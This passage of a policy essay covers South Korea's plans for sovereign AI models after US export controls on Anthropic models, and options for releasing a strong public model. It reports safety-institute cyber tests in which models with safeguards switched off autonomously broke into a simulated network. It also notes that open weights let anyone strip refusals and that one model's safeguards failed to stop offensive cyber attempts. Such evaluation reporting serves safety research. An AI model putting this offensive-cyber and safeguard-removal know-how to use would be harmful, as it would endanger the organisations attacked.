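The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June, stating that exporting the models no longer required a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable 5's cyber abilities harder to abuse. Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available again worldwide the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions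 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The interruption was short, and customers could use an older Anthropic model in the meantime. But a ministry that relied on Mythos 5 to protect its networks would have lost it without warning because of a decision in another country. On 16 July, about two weeks after the controls ended, Bae announced that South Korea would build its own cybersecurity model. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links the plan to the episode and describes similar investment in Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU.

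The episode is a strong argument for having a model that runs domestically, but a much weaker one for publishing its weights. South Korea could keep the weights on government servers and be just as safe from an American order. Only countries that can't train a strong model themselves need published weights.

Anthropic could end the dispute by tightening its safeguards to satisfy the US government. If someone finds a dangerous jailbreak in an open-weight model, its developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies already in use.

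### What South Korea plans to build

South Korea has two projects in addition to its current contest for a national model.

| | Cybersecurity model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find software vulnerabilities and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers | Compete with leading Chinese open models |
| Method | Fine-tune existing Korean models | Pool chips, data and researchers |
| Public money | Not announced | 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) |
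| Timetable | Public sector by the end of 2026; companies possibly later | Start in March 2027 |
| Open weights? | Not announced | Not announced |
| Safety conditions | Not announced | Not announced |

*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government expects to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data for the frontier model. Participating companies must match the public investment with private money. About 83 percent of the public money would thus go on American chips, so the project would reduce South Korea's dependence on foreign models but not on foreign hardware.

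Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung confirmed the sum in November. According to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), the government will invite bids once parliament passes the 2027 budget in December, and it could choose a winner as early as February. Single companies, consortia and specially created companies can all apply.

The Korean government hasn't settled on one description of its goal. Nam reports that the model should compete with leading Chinese open models, while The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) describes a model on par with the global frontier. Releasing a model that only matches what Chinese companies have already published would add little risk, but one that matches the best closed models would give attackers abilities they can't download today.

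Lee quotes Bae as saying the extra project is meant to respond to cyber threats and solve problems humanity has not yet solved. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objects that next year's frontier will be different from today's, and wants the government to say clearly what it aims to achieve and how long it will take. A clear target would also help safety planning, because testers can't prepare for dangerous abilities until someone decides how capable the model should be.

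The number of chips gives some idea of the scale. Suppose each new chip were only as fast as the older Nvidia chips in the current contest, and the developers used 40 percent of that speed:

10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Training would then pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold after about 13 days and South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 129 days. The Vera Rubin chips are faster, so training would probably pass both sooner. Unlike the contest models, the frontier model could therefore fall under the safety duties in both laws, even with an open-source licence.

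The funding may also discourage publishing the weights. The government wants to buy shares, possibly through a special company, so that the public benefits from the returns. Earning a return is harder when competitors can download the model for free, and the private investors are likely to see this too. The decision whether to release the weights could then depend more on revenue than on safety.

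The Swiss team, by contrast, isn't trying to compete at the frontier, although EPFL promises regular updates that expand the model's abilities. Apertus can improve every year and still add little marginal risk if other open models improve at least as fast. The Korean project aims for the frontier, so it would fail by its own standard if it never gained on other open models.

### What an open frontier model could do

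In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test than The Last Ones. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
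|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so a real company with a good security team would be harder to break into.

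AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. They come much closer to showing what someone could do with an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring. An attacker targeting many companies could then run as many copies as they had chips for.

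Open models also tend to be cheap. In AISI's July tests, a long attack run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but its low price lets an attacker make many more attempts.

If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent advances. If they do, comparable Chinese weights may be public before South Korea finishes its frontier model. Otherwise, or if Chinese companies withhold such models, South Korea would face the decision first.

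### Options for releasing a strong public model

Developers and researchers have tried or proposed several alternatives to publishing everything at once.

| Option | Example or proponent | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Moonshot | Outsiders wait for the weights |
| Removing dangerous abilities before release | Moonshot | The public version is less useful, including for defence |
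| Hosted access | OpenAI | Users can't keep, inspect or freely change the model |
| Closed weights for government use | South Korea's cybersecurity model, at least at first | Most people can't use the model at all |
| Joint international laboratory | CLAIRE, a European research network | Depends on whether the members publish |

In a staged release, the developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but Moonshot still released the weights. It again planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is long enough for a quick test but not for companies to fix the flaws a strong model might find.

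A public developer could lengthen the stage before open release, giving software makers and security agencies access for several months. It would also need to be willing to cancel the release if the tests went badly, or the delay would achieve little. A long wait would hold back universities and small companies that want to build on the model, but they would still get the weights if the release went ahead.

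Removing dangerous abilities allows the weights to be public from the start. Moonshot's results suggest that filtering cyber data lowers hacking ability only moderately, perhaps because general coding skill is enough for much of the work. Further training on the missing data might restore the lost ability. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing hacking ability takes away some of that help.

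Hosted access protects the public much better than open weights do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safeguards. The company did so because Astra might reach its "Critical" level, which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricts and monitors accounts it considers high-risk more closely, which it can do only because it runs the service.

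A state could offer hosted access on its own servers. Its citizens would be safe from a foreign cut-off, but they would have to trust their government with their prompts. Foreign users would depend on that government as they now depend on American companies.

Zingg and colleagues recommend deciding separately whether to release weights, data and code. A public developer could host a strong model and keep its weights private, but publish its training data and code. Researchers could still study the data. A rival with thousands of chips could use the material to train a similar model, but an ordinary criminal couldn't. Outsiders couldn't examine the weights, so the developer would have to give independent testers direct access.

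Bae expects governments to take more control of the strongest models, and told reporters that "they're almost like nuclear weapons". If the comparison is right, the weights should stay in a few secure places, since keeping them closed protects nobody if someone steals them. This would be an awkward change for public developers, whose projects often involve many universities and rely on sharing files freely.

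In a joint laboratory, several countries would share the cost and control. CLAIRE has long called for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together, and wants it to serve open research. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, a single secure laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Their proposal would rule out open weights, which CLAIRE's could produce. Under either proposal, governments would have to agree on who may use the model, and a country that fears dependence on the United States may also be unwilling to depend on a committee's decisions.

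South Korea can still settle these questions before it spends the money. The ministry could require applicants to let outside experts test the model with its refusals removed and after fine-tuning on dangerous material. It could then allow publication only if the model is no better at serious attacks than the models people can already download. If the model is better, the ministry could offer hosted access instead.
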